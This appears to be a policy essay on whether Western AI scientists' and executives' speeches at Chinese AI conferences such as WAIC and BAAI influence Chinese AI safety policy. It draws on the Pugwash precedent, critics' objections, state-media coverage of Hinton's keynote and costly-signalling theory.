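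Noema credits the conferences with influencing several treaties. A 1972 Soviet review in the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading Soviet participant, did the same (Evangelista 2023, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*), though participants have reason to rate their own work highly. The best-documented case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited each superpower to two systems for shooting down incoming missiles.

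American scientists had come to believe that anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems were dangerous. If one country built them, the other's cheapest response would be to add warheads, which would speed up the arms race. The systems would also work better against retaliation from a country that had already been hit than against a full attack, so each side would have a reason to strike first in a crisis. *Arms control physics* (von Hippel, 1989) recounts that in 1964 the Americans made this case to Soviet scientists and proposed a treaty.

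The Soviet scientists were unconvinced at first. Rani, whose 2022 case study on the Effective Altruism Forum draws mainly on Evangelista's research, writes that the head of the Soviet delegation was very sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. Soviet participants had access to Leonid Brezhnev and other leaders, directly or through senior colleagues. In 1967 a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about missile defence at a conference, which caught the leaders' attention. The Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972.

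Rani tested six common claims about Track II dialogue against this history.

| Claim about unofficial talks | Rani's verdict on Pugwash |
|---|---|
| They generate new policy ideas | No positive evidence |
| They change participants' minds | Strong evidence |
| Those changes would not have happened otherwise | Weak evidence |
| Participants carry the ideas into government policy | Weak evidence |
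| They share information and build relationships | None for information; strong for relationships |
| They advance solutions that both sides can accept | Weak evidence |

The evidence is weakest on the most important point, whether the scientists influenced the treaty. Few records survive of what anyone told Soviet leaders. Rani considers it about equally likely that the leaders had concluded that missile defence did not work and would have signed anyway. Pugwash is also a famous success, so it is weak evidence of what a typical dialogue achieves. Rani argues that it is still worth studying because a few big successes may account for most of the value of all such talks.

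### How far the comparison holds

A keynote in Shanghai has little in common with the meetings that changed Soviet minds, which were small and private and let participants return to an argument several times. Even the main Pugwash conferences gave participants too little time together. Hinton's audience heard a lecture he had given elsewhere, and other versions were online. In 1957 Soviet scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy with Americans. Evangelista observes that contacts between China and the United States are much more extensive, which makes any single meeting less special.

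Pugwash also had routes into both governments. A Harvard–MIT seminar on arms control around 1960, which Evangelista places in the same network, included Henry Kissinger, McGeorge Bundy and Jerome Wiesner, who all later advised presidents. But Hinton and Bengio live in Canada, and the American labs mostly stayed away from WAIC. Contact in the other direction has begun in Congress, where Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xue Lan joined Tegmark on Bernie Sanders's panel in 2026, according to Pekingnology, though Sanders opposes the administration that would have to negotiate.

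The Chinese side looks more like the Soviet one. Evangelista asks whether Chinese scientists have the privileged access that Soviet scientists had, and whether leaders could follow their advice if the security establishment opposed it. Zheng Nanning's 2025 briefing of the Politburo suggests some scientists do have access, but it doesn't answer the second question.

Other differences make an agreement on AI harder. The Soviet economy was falling behind and the arms race was expensive, so Moscow had its own reasons to want limits, while China's economy is strong. Tse himself points out that dangerous progress in AI is harder to detect than a nuclear test or missile launch.

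The Pugwash record helps supporters on one point, because it shows that a host's wish for good publicity doesn't rule out real influence. The Soviet government hoped to use the conferences for propaganda and tried to control its delegation, yet Soviet scientists still changed their minds. Officials monitoring the discussions also learned about the American arguments.

Supporters also answer the complaint that keynotes are public by arguing that the conference gives people a reason to travel and that private meetings happen around it. In 2025 IDAIS met in Shanghai just before WAIC, and Triolo describes closed-door safety discussions in 2026. Steven Kelly writes in *Ahead of Beijing* that his American institute had tested ideas about loss of control in Shanghai and Beijing before that year's Trump–Xi summit, and he calls WAIC the next opportunity "to go deeper".

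Russell and Andrew Yao discussed AI safety in public at the BAAI conference in June 2023, as Wallstreetcn reported in *Turing Award winner Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023). That October, they convened the first IDAIS meeting with Bengio and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The conference discussion may have helped lead to IDAIS, though they might have started it anyway. The group also met in Venice in 2024 without a Chinese conference nearby, so a keynote is at most one way to bring people together.

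### What the argument predicts

Supporters differ about how much to expect. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* contrasts the AI safety community with people who have negotiated with China, and recommends starting with one or two narrow subjects. Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes the modest case that each country makes the most important decisions at home, while contact helps both countries build safer systems and learn what the other is doing. Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US-China dialogue* quotes a participant in the think tank's talks with Tsinghua, who says the talks rest on mutual interest, not trust.

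If the argument is right, several things should follow:

- Chinese policy should take up specific ideas that visitors raised, such as loss of control or red lines, and people who took part in the meetings should have helped to put them there. If the same language appeared before the visits, or came from officials with no connection to them, that would count against the visitors' influence.
- New official talks should go better than those in Geneva in 2024. The two sides should arrive with similar agendas and use terms that their experts have already worked out.
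- Even without a treaty, Chinese and American developers should adopt some of each other's tests and safety practices. The modest version of the argument depends heavily on this.
- Influence should appear mainly when leaders already have other reasons to act, as they did in 1972. A long period without results would not refute the argument, but a missed opportunity would hurt it: governments that wanted an agreement and made no use of what the scientists had prepared.

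## The case that foreign speakers serve Beijing's aims

Three days after Altman addressed the BAAI conference, the journalist Geoffrey Cain testified before a US Senate subcommittee on human rights. Cain says China expelled him in 2017 while he was researching a book on surveillance in Xinjiang. In his written testimony, *America, the Vanguard of Democracy, Must Stand Up to China's AI Totalitarianism*, Cain (2023) called the speech "curious and mind-boggling". The testimony is probably the fullest statement of the argument against such appearances.

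Cain's main concern is who controls AI in China. He had interviewed Uyghurs who once worked for Chinese intelligence and helped set up the surveillance systems in Xinjiang, which then targeted them too. They described how party leaders had direct influence over companies such as Huawei. Chinese law also requires people to help the intelligence services on request. If Cain is right, a foreigner who works with a Chinese laboratory on safety cannot keep the results from the police, whatever the laboratory's scientists want. He concluded that American technologists would "unwittingly assist CCP goals if they cooperate too eagerly" with institutions tied to the state. (He also repeated Bloomberg's misleading claim that Altman had asked China to help shape safety rules, but his argument doesn't depend on it.)

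NewsBusters, a conservative site that criticises the American media, objected in *WHAT?* (2023), published the same day, that Altman's "knowledge-sharing" would include the Chinese Communist Party. Few other critics have written about the conferences directly. Thome calls WAIC a vehicle for promoting China's technological might, but doesn't tell foreigners to stay away.

No member of Congress seems to have argued against speaking at AI conferences in China. Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, came closest when he attacked Bernie Sanders's 2026 panel on AI safety for giving Chinese experts "a seat at the table". According to Fox News, Harrigan pointed out that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up whose founders had moved to Singapore. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, also objected to partnering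 with the Chinese Communist Party in discussions of AI. Both men were talking about Chinese guests in Washington, but their complaint that China gains from American openness without returning it could also apply to conferences in Shanghai.

### Prestige

The organisers are open about wanting famous guests. China Daily's (2025) short history of WAIC lists "the prominence of guests" among the improvements of the 2021 edition, along with audience traffic and media coverage. *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference*, Wang's (2025) report on the 2025 opening for the same newspaper, begins with the "stellar cast" and its 12 prizewinners before mentioning the premier.

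Carnegie Endowment analysts see a similar motive behind the Chinese government's support for CnAISDA, the network that ran the 2025 safety plenary. They think the government supports it mainly so that China can take part in global discussions of AI. A Nobel laureate's appearance at the plenary serves that aim regardless of what he says.

This is good evidence of what the hosts want, but any one guest probably adds little. WAIC had almost as many laureates in 2026 without Hinton as in 2025 with him. Thome notes that at the 2026 conference Xi offered 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars. A developing country deciding whether to join a Chinese-led organisation probably cares more about those places than about the keynote.

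### Hinton's keynote in the state media

Critics also suspect that Chinese state media pick out whatever suits Beijing from a guest's speech. Hinton's 2025 keynote is a good test because Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on China and technology, published a nearly complete text. It was translated back from Chinese, so individual words are unreliable. An article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, *'Godfather of AI' warns governments to collaborate before it's too late*, preserves some of his original English.

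The table compares three Chinese accounts with those two sources. It has no separate column for the Shanghai government's website because the site reprinted the China Daily report in full.

| Hinton's point | Xinhua feature | Wang in China Daily | Jin and Qian in Yicai |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is like a tiger cub | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| The grown tiger may kill its owner | Softened to "beyond our control" | Softened to "a dangerous situation" | Kept |
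| People won't be able to switch off a smarter AI | Left out | Left out | Kept |
| Countries are unlikely to cooperate on cyberattacks, weapons or fake videos | Left out | Kept in general terms | Kept in general terms, from an interview |
| A country that learned to prevent a takeover would share the method | Replaced by a call for global cooperation | Countries will cooperate on the research | Kept, from an interview |
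| Making AI benevolent is a separate problem from making it smart | Left out | Kept | Left out |
| Nobody yet knows how to make a very intelligent AI benevolent | Left out | Left out | Left out |

The best evidence for the critics is Xinhua's *Bridging global intelligence divide* (2025), a long feature on China's plans for making AI more inclusive. It includes two paragraphs on Hinton under the heading "Mobilizing global wisdom", then covers China's action plan for AI governance and Chinese companies selling AI abroad. The government's Belt and Road website republished the feature the next day.

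Xinhua also changed Hinton's meaning in two places. It reported him as stressing that no single nation could tackle the risks alone. In the Geopolitechs text he suggests almost the reverse, that one country might find a way to prevent a takeover and would then probably share it. Xinhua's version is closer to the case Premier Li Qiang had made at the same conference for a world AI organisation. Xinhua also reported that Hinton called for AI that is "powerful and subservient", but he wanted AI to be benevolent because he doubted that people could keep a much smarter system obedient.

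Wang's report in the state newspaper is fairer. She included Hinton's doubts about cooperation against dangerous uses of AI, and quoted him as saying that the techniques for making AI benevolent "may be moderately independent" of those for making it smarter. In the Geopolitechs newsletter's translation, he calls benevolence a different challenge, without that qualification.

The Shanghai government's own *What can we learn from AI empowerment* (2025) was blander, presenting Hinton and Bengio as pioneers whose insights reinforced the case for an international network on AI. In the Chinese readout of Hinton's meeting with Chen Jining, translated by Geopolitechs, the guests called development and safety equally critical. The Shanghai government's shorter English version left that remark out. If officials talked about safety mainly to impress foreigners, they would more likely have cut it from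 the Chinese version.

People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, was even more selective. Its August commentary on WAIC, *Building global solidarity to advance AI for good* (He, 2025), leaves out Hinton and mentions Bengio only for the view that AI products should be treated as global public goods. Li Qiang had used almost the same phrase in his opening speech. The commentary omits that Bengio is best known for warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. It endorses China's proposed organisation and mentions AI's "new and complex risks" without naming any.

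Any newspaper has to shorten a lecture, so omissions alone are weak evidence. Xinhua's changes and the People's Daily commentary are stronger evidence because they present the foreign guests as closer to the premier's position. But state media also left out material that would have suited Beijing. RT reports that Hinton told journalists that cooperation might be "difficult" for the United States under "its current administration", and neither the Xinhua feature nor Wang's report includes this. One feature also doesn't show how Xinhua covered Hinton elsewhere.

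The Geopolitechs text contains nothing about Chinese surveillance or censorship, so the editors had no such criticism to remove. Hinton named China in a December interview, when he warned that AI would make it easier for governments to suppress dissent. Critics concerned about human rights could fairly ask why he didn't say so on the main stage in July.

### Altman in the Global Times

Global Times edited Altman more lightly in 2023. It printed his words about verification and noted that he had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. It also kept the Chinese proverb he used, about a journey of a thousand miles beginning with a single step, but left out his condition that sharing research must respect intellectual property.

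Global Times reported in its opening paragraph that Altman noted China could play "a significant role". Bloomberg went further, reporting that he said China could play "a key role" in shaping the guardrails, so the American news agency did more than the Chinese state newspaper to present Altman as an advocate for Beijing. Global Times made political use of the speech mainly by ending its story with a Chinese researcher's attack on American technology controls, which a reader could easily take for Altman's view too.

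### What "safety" means in China

A guest who praises China's commitment to AI safety may unintentionally endorse political control. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, treats AI safety in China as a form of that control. It examines how Chinese language models censor politically sensitive images and how the police and courts use AI. Cain cites draft rules from April 2023 that would require chatbots to follow "socialist core values". A Chinese official could count a model's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre as a safety success.

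The Human Rights Foundation (2026) adds that the Chinese state has silenced the journalists, lawyers and labour advocates who might challenge harmful uses of AI. It warns against mistaking the lack of visible opposition for public agreement, and says that pursuing guardrails on AI must not mean ignoring repression.

This objection seems stronger than the one about prestige, because a polite exchange about safety can hide a real disagreement. But it applies mostly to speakers who leave "safety" vague. Hinton talked about machines taking control from people, which nobody could mistake for a defence of censorship. His reported remark to a vice minister that AI "must remain under human control" is easier to misuse, since it leaves open which humans should have control.

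### Sharing a platform with sanctioned companies

In October 2019, the United States put 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang. The Commerce Department alleged that they were implicated in "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" (Fortune, 2019). The 28 included SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, three of China's leading AI start-ups. Huawei had been on the list since May.

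These companies have been among WAIC's leading exhibitors. Qu described Huawei and SenseTime as the main attractions in the year when Qualcomm was the only American sponsor. Later conferences also featured sanctioned companies:

- **2024:** SenseTime launched a language model that it said rivalled OpenAI's GPT-4o, as Quartz (2024) reported.
- **2025:** Huawei, SenseTime and iFlytek exhibited in the hall for core technologies. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2025 to showcase global AI innovation in Shanghai* (2025) listed Google, Amazon Web Services and Cisco in the same hall.
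- **2026:** SenseTime unveiled its new flagship model, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Lin-gang companies showcase latest innovations at WAIC* (2026).

Chinese technology executives also use the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) to argue that American sanctions will fail. NDTV reported that Zhang Ping'an, who runs Huawei's cloud business, told a forum at the 2024 conference that people should "abandon" the idea that China cannot lead in AI without the most advanced chips. Liu Qingfeng, the chairman of iFlytek, made a similar argument.

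Cain was referring to the BAAI conference, where executives from Huawei and iFlytek also spoke, when he said that Altman should "figure out who he's working with". The facts are solid, but they show only an association, not any help to those companies. The Entity List doesn't forbid appearing on the same programme as a listed company. Google and Amazon, which exhibited at the trade fair, are arguably more open to criticism than a scientist who came to warn about AI. Still, Xinhua presented the two together, in a feature that reported Hinton's warning and promoted iFlytek's newest model.

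### Technology controls and expertise

Cain wants tighter limits on technology exports and calls working with Chinese companies and government bodies "misguided idealism". A critic could also argue that friendly speeches in China weaken Western support for those limits, though Cain doesn't explicitly do so. PBS reported that at WAIC 2026 Xi called for "a symphony of global cooperation" in AI and objected in the same speech to the "overstretching" of national security. A foreign guest who praises cooperation at such an event can seem to agree with both.

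There is little sign that this has changed Western policy. In Shanghai, Eric Schmidt called for cooperation, but he had also helped shape the Biden administration's restrictions on chip exports, according to OODA Loop, a technology and security news site. After Altman's 2023 speech, OpenAI moved towards a harder line on Chinese AI, though Altman doubted that chip controls would work.

When Washington loosened its controls in 2025, money was the more obvious reason. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) mentions a deal under which Nvidia would sell its H20 chips to China and the US government would get 15 per cent of the revenue. Twenty former US officials and security experts opposed the deal in a letter.

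The examples critics give of expertise passing to a rival have little to do with speeches, though the fear is reasonable in general. Cain points to Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, which trained many people who later founded or led companies such as SenseTime and Megvii. The AP investigation found that American technology laid the foundation for China's surveillance system, mostly through sales. Until August 2025, Thermo Fisher used its website to market DNA kits to Chinese police as suited to a population that included Uyghurs and Tibetans. Campaign for Uyghurs (2026), an advocacy group, worries about research and data-sharing.

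A lecture transfers much less expertise than a job or a sale. Hinton had given most of his lecture before, and Altman's examples of safety research were general descriptions of work that OpenAI had already made public. The risk of transferring expertise is greater in private workshops, where researchers can ask detailed questions, and would be greater still if countries began to exchange safety techniques, as Hinton proposed.

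### Would staying away help?

Supporters of the visits reply that Chinese audiences did hear the warnings. Yicai put the risk of an AI takeover in its headline and printed Hinton's argument that people could not simply switch AI off. Sixth Tone, another Shanghai outlet, reported that experts at the conference had called for stronger safeguards. According to Geopolitechs, Hinton's speech and slides spread quickly through Chinese AI groups on WeChat, the country's main messaging app. This rebuts the charge that Beijing suppressed the warnings, but not the narrower charge that its most political outlets left them out or softened them.

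Supporters of attending also argue that a boycott would leave the stage to others. The 2026 conference gives this some support. Hinton, Schmidt and Musk were absent, but Xi opened the event in front of the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand, and the UN secretary-general spoke. If Bengio had stayed away too, the organisers could still have invited Richard Sutton, who thinks fear of AI is exaggerated. This is awkward for supporters, though, because if WAIC does just as well without famous scientists, its hosts have less reason to listen to the ones who come.

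Critics are therefore right that the hosts seek prestige, that the most political media outlets slant guests' words towards official positions, and that sanctioned companies take part in the same event. They have much less evidence that the speeches weaken export controls or pass on valuable knowledge. A speaker who accepts the first three points could still go, but should say which danger they mean, publish the full speech and say something about surveillance.

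If the critics are right, we should expect Chinese officials to keep citing foreign guests in support of Chinese initiatives such as WAICO without acting on the guests' specific requests, such as verifiable red lines. New Chinese rules on AI "safety" would mostly tighten control over model output, with little about systems that escape human control. Western governments or companies would also soften their position on technology controls after such visits and cite cooperation as the reason. The critics would have to reconsider if China accepted limits on its own laboratories that foreigners could check, because a government interested only in publicity would have no reason to accept them.

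Another test would be whether the organisers tolerated a guest who used the main stage to condemn surveillance in Xinjiang. Critics would expect them to drop the guest or cut the passage from the published video. Neither Altman nor Hinton condemned the surveillance on stage.

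## The case that the speeches cost little and prove little

Sceptics think both supporters and critics take the speeches too seriously. Altman signed no agreement when he spoke to a Beijing audience in June 2023, and nobody could have penalised OpenAI for ignoring what he said. An executive already planning to shut out Chinese developers could have given the same talk, so it told listeners little about what OpenAI would do. Sceptics expect chips, elections and commercial rivalry to shape later events, much as they would have without the speeches.

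Few people have made this argument about AI conferences in particular. It draws on research into how governments convince their rivals that they mean what they say.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

A promise is hard to believe when a liar would also gain from making it. One solution is a costly signal, an act too burdensome for an insincere party to imitate. Its opposite is cheap talk, which is equally easy for the speaker whether it is true or false.

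*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders tie their hands when they ensure that they will suffer if they later break their word, for example by making a promise so publicly that voters would punish them for dropping it. They sink costs when they pay in advance, for example by mobilising troops.

Suppose an AI company tells its foreign rivals that it will test its next model before release, although skipping the tests would save $50 million. It could tie its hands by signing a contract to forfeit $80 million if it skips them. An honest company would lose nothing by signing, while a cheat would end up $30 million worse off. Or the company could sink costs by spending $60 million on a testing centre straight away. But that money is gone whether or not the company runs the tests, so the centre is convincing only if being believed is worth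 less than $60 million to a cheat. If it were worth $200 million, a cheat would build the centre too.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think this problem is severe for a government trying to reassure others about very powerful AI. A country that planned to dominate its rivals would gain even more from their trust than a peaceful country would, so it would gladly make the same sacrifices up front.

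Small costs may not make a signal much more credible either. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) reports experiments in which most kinds of signal were no more convincing at a low cost than at no cost, and became more credible only when the cost was high. The exception was a cost that senders pay in advance but can recover by keeping their word. If this result applies to conferences, speakers who fly to Shanghai are barely more persuasive to officials than those who appear by video.

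CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives examples of costlier signals in AI, including investment in testing facilities and long-term accounting for the chips in data centres. In his Beijing speech, Altman asked for verifiable trust but did not commit OpenAI to any such measure.

### Five appearances compared

| Appearance | Cost to the speaker | What he promised | What he stood to gain | Did later conduct match? |
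|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, BAAI 2023 | A video call and some criticism in Washington | Nothing binding | A reputation for responsibility; influence over future rules | Partly: OpenAI staff met Chinese experts, but the company later lobbied against Chinese AI |
| Musk, WAIC 2019–2023 | One trip, then videos | Nothing on safety; forecast dates for self-driving cars | Goodwill for Tesla's factory and sales | Tesla missed the dates; Musk backed a Californian AI safety bill in 2024 |
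| Schmidt, WAIC 2025 | A trip and some political risk at home | Nothing; proposed red lines and exchanges | Access to Chinese leaders; goodwill for his foundations' investments | No promise to check |
| Hinton, WAIC 2025 | A painful journey | Nothing; proposed a network of institutes | Attention for his warnings | Yes: he has made the same case elsewhere |
| Bengio, WAIC 2026 | Little | Nothing; presented the UN's work | Support for the UN process, and perhaps for LawZero, his safety non-profit | Yes, so far: he joined an appeal for a global safety body in October |

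None of the five promised anything that a Chinese official could later hold him to. Hinton and Bengio have the best records partly because neither runs a frontier lab or a government, so they only had to keep saying what they believed to be consistent.

Hinton probably made the largest personal sacrifice to speak. He flew to Shanghai despite severe back trouble, which is some evidence that he is sincere. His departure from Google in 2023 is better evidence, since he wanted to talk freely about AI's dangers, though he was 75 and could have retired anyway, so he gave up less than it seems. But a Chinese official can't learn from either act what Google or the US government will do.

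A public speech could commit a speaker to a promise if the audience at home wanted it kept. Altman faced the opposite pressure. Three days after his Beijing speech, Geoffrey Cain attacked it in the Senate, and no important group in America was likely to punish OpenAI for becoming less friendly to China. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish even their own leaders for breaking promises to foreign adversaries, particularly if the country seemed to benefit.

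Altman's later conduct doesn't prove that he was insincere in June 2023. He may have meant what he said and changed his mind later. Patell and Guest point out that theories of signalling usually assume that a government's aims stay fixed, when in reality its leaders are replaced or change their minds. The same happens in companies. But a Chinese listener who had relied on the speech would have been in much the same position as if Altman had lied.

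Chinese officials could also mistake an executive's views for those of the American government. CSET warns that companies' interests may differ from those of their home countries. But Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military experts responded to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. An official who thought the same way might have taken Altman's invitation as a message from Washington, even though Washington's chip controls suggested something quite different.

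### What Musk and Schmidt had at stake in China

Musk had a large financial interest in China. When he debated Jack Ma in Shanghai in August 2019, Tesla was finishing a car factory there. According to its annual reports, Tesla's revenue from China was about $3 billion that year and $21.7 billion in 2023, more than a fifth of the company's total. Tesla also needed Chinese regulators to approve the self-driving software he promoted in his WAIC videos.

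These interests gave Musk a good reason to appear and to be polite, but they don't explain his warnings about superintelligence, which don't help him sell cars. A skeptic could find another motive in 2023, because Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, within a week of telling WAIC that governments should oversee superintelligence. He had started late, and rules that slowed the leading companies would have helped him catch up. His support for the California bill is stronger evidence that he meant the warnings, since the bill's safety requirements would have applied to xAI too.

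From 2019 to 2021, Eric Schmidt chaired a US government commission on AI and national security that warned about China. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* (2024) found from tax filings that in 2019 one of his foundations put nearly $17 million into a fund that feeds money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm with many AI investments. The foundation's most recent filing at the time showed that it still held a stake worth more than $16 million. Another Schmidt foundation held shares in Tencent and Alibaba. The commission's final report described Hillhouse as a "$60 billion behemoth" that America had to compete with.

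The Hillhouse stake looks less important beside the foundation's total assets, of which it was about 1 per cent. The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation's *Return of Private Foundation* (2022) reports assets of $1.7 billion at the end of 2021 and lists Schmidt as the fund's unpaid president. Profits in a charitable foundation don't belong to him, although he helps decide how to use them. The same return lists a salary of $176,125 for Ylli Bajraktari, the head of Schmidt's think tank, which campaigns for America to stay ahead of China. The foundation was therefore paying for that work while it had money in China's AI industry. A later filing on ProPublica still names both men among the fund's officers.

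Schmidt's public position has also changed. *The Bridge Builder* (Northrop, 2022) recounts that as head of Google he wanted the company to stay in China even after a major cyberattack in 2009, but later worked to help America compete. In Beijing in November 2019, he told Fu Ying, the former Chinese vice foreign minister, that America should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy. Weeks earlier, his commission had told Congress that it feared rivals would use AI to threaten Americans and their values. In 2023 he opposed a six-month pause on new models because it would "simply benefit China".

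Schmidt had advocated something like his Shanghai proposals at home. In an earlier essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he wrote that rivals should explore limits on AI's capabilities even as they compete. Four months before WAIC, Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'* that Schmidt and two co-authors were calling for deterrence, transparency and international cooperation. So his ideas about limits were more than politeness to his hosts. His praise for the "tremendous progress" of Chinese models is easier to discount, because it pleased his hosts and he gave up nothing by saying it.

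### Chinese doubts about American sincerity

Many Chinese commentators doubt American calls to manage AI's dangers together because the United States also tries to stop China from buying the chips it needs. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the researchers Zhang Ao, Yu Yue and Li Ziyi made this argument in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). They called chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in talks on AI.

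Events during the visit gave the researchers mixed evidence. Reuters reported that the United States had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, each of which could buy up to 75,000. But American rules gave the US government a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made China worry about tampering. Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips when the researchers wrote. They saw the approvals as a compromise by a US government that wanted to keep the Chinese market without giving China a stable supply of advanced computing power. They added that Beijing might see accepting the terms as recognising Washington's authority over supply-chain rules.

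They also objected to Anthropic's report on AI leadership, which the company published while Trump was in Beijing. Fudan University describes it as a call for measures to slow China's AI development, and the researchers list it as a sign of pressure in America for tighter controls. Ten months earlier, Anthropic's Sam Bowman had signed the Shanghai Consensus.

These positions can be consistent. A company that fears dangerous AI may want scientists to share safety research and also want fewer countries to have the hardware to build it. But a company using safety as an excuse to hold back a competitor would say the same things. A Chinese official can't tell from speeches and signatures which motive a company has, which is why the Fudan researchers would rather watch access to chips.

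Graylin and colleagues report that several Chinese developers made a bolder argument to Alvin Wang Graylin at WAIC 2026. They said that if America really cared about safety, it would let them have more computing power, because laboratories that are short of it are more likely to cut corners. They may be partly right, since testing a model also takes computing power. But the developers would benefit from having more chips, and nothing would stop a laboratory from using them to build a stronger model instead.

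The request Graylin heard most often was for Washington to take Chinese firms off its sanctions and export-control lists, which his contacts presented as an easy and clear sign of good faith. In Fearon's terms, this would be a better signal than a speech because America would give something up. It would still be a weak signal if the government could put the firms back on the lists whenever it liked.

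Beijing's appeals for cooperation deserve the same suspicion. Graylin describes the sceptical view that China gives up little by making its offers, which would require much more of Washington. Xi praised openness at WAIC in July 2026. That same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. If they impose these controls, China will be restricting its best technology in much the same way it criticises others for doing.

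A milder complaint is that Western experts sometimes leave out their Chinese colleagues. In the opinion article *The West is debating AI's future with half the world absent*, Huang (2026) and Frederik Anseel noted that more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed an open letter on AI's effects on the world economy, none of them from China. They thought the omission was unintentional, but it is still awkward for people who say that China must be part of the discussion. Adding a few Chinese signatories would have been a much smaller concession than relaxing chip controls.

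### When cheap talk is informative

Economists reply to the sceptics that even a statement that requires no sacrifice can be believable when the speaker has no reason to lie. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company choosing between a demanding job and an easy one for a new employee, Sally. If Sally would be miserable in a job that didn't match her ability, she will tell the truth about her ability and the company can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it regardless of her ability, the company can't rely on what she says.

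Most cases fall in between, and Farrell and Rabin summarise a model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel that covers them. Suppose an executive knows how dangerous AI is on a scale from 0 to 10, every level is equally likely, and he wants officials to believe a number one point higher than the truth. Officials who know this will subtract a point, so he will add another, and exact numbers soon become meaningless. But he can still tell them honestly whether the danger is minor (below 3) or serious (above 3). Officials will then assume the average for each range, 1.5 for "minor" and 6.5 for "serious". If the true level is 2, he wants them to believe 3, and 1.5 is closer to 3 than 6.5 is, so he says "minor". The more his interests differ from theirs, the vaguer his statements have to be for officials to believe them.

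This fits Hinton's view that rival governments will cooperate to prevent an AI takeover but not on cyberattacks or autonomous weapons. By the same logic, Chinese officials have reason to listen when an American says that AI might escape everyone's control, but much less reason to believe him when he says that his country won't exploit its lead.

A scientist with nothing to sell is also easier to believe than an executive. Altman's company would benefit if people thought AI was enormously powerful, and might also benefit from rules that burdened smaller competitors. Hinton had no laboratory to promote. He has some personal interest, since his warnings bring him attention and he now has a book coming out, but he had already won the Nobel Prize when he went to Shanghai and hardly needed the speech to be famous.

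Listeners can also compare what a speaker tells different groups. Farrell and Gibbons show in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that a second audience can make a speaker more or less honest with the first. Hinton gave his standard lecture in Shanghai, and nothing in it flattered Chinese listeners in particular, so he was unlikely to be saying what his hosts wanted to hear. Altman's 2024 essay for American readers, however, had a quite different emphasis from his Beijing speech.

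Patell and Guest call private diplomatic assurances cheap talk, but they also think officials who emphasise the same aims over a long period provide some evidence of what they want. One conference speech can't provide such evidence, though a series of speeches and meetings might, especially if some involved people who could make commitments. Most of the Western speakers who kept coming to China couldn't make commitments.

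Hinton's visit is good evidence that a leading scientist sincerely fears losing control of AI, and a Chinese official could reasonably take the danger more seriously because of it. It is no evidence that America will slow down or share its methods. Altman ran a company that could have acted on his speech, so Chinese listeners could have learned more from him than from Hinton. He could have backed up the speech by announcing a funded safety project with Chinese researchers, or by letting outside inspectors into OpenAI first. Because he took no such step, the speech was reasonable evidence that he thought alignment was difficult but poor evidence of how OpenAI would treat China.

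## Did the visits change Chinese policy on AI safety?

Chinese leaders now speak openly about the risk of losing control of AI. Xi Jinping said in his WAIC keynote on 17 July 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In November a writer in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI might threaten human survival. Hinton had given a very similar warning at WAIC in Shanghai 16 months earlier. But much of the official language is older than his visit, so the similarity doesn't show that he persuaded Chinese leaders.

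### The order of events

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a list of official statements compiled by the American AI safety institute MIRI, dates China's interest in global AI governance to at least 2017, the year before WAIC began. The table lists the main visits alongside the Chinese statements most directly related to human control.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | A government expert committee's ethical norms require that AI always remain under human control |
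| June 2023 | Altman and Hinton address the BAAI conference by video |
| January 2024 | Premier Li Qiang, at Davos, calls human control over AI a red line |
| March 2024 | IDAIS scientists meet in Beijing and propose red lines |
| July 2024 | WAIC issues the Shanghai Declaration |
| September 2024 | A national safety framework describes AI competing with people for control |
| December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies sign voluntary safety commitments |
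| April 2025 | Zheng Nanning briefs the Politburo on AI |
| July 2025 | Hinton visits Shanghai; WAIC holds its first safety plenary and issues an action plan |
| September 2025 | An expanded framework makes "preventing loss of control" a principle |
| May 2026 | Regulators issue guidelines on AI agents |
| July 2026 | Xi mentions loss of control at WAIC |
| November 2026 | Qiushi publishes its warning about human survival |

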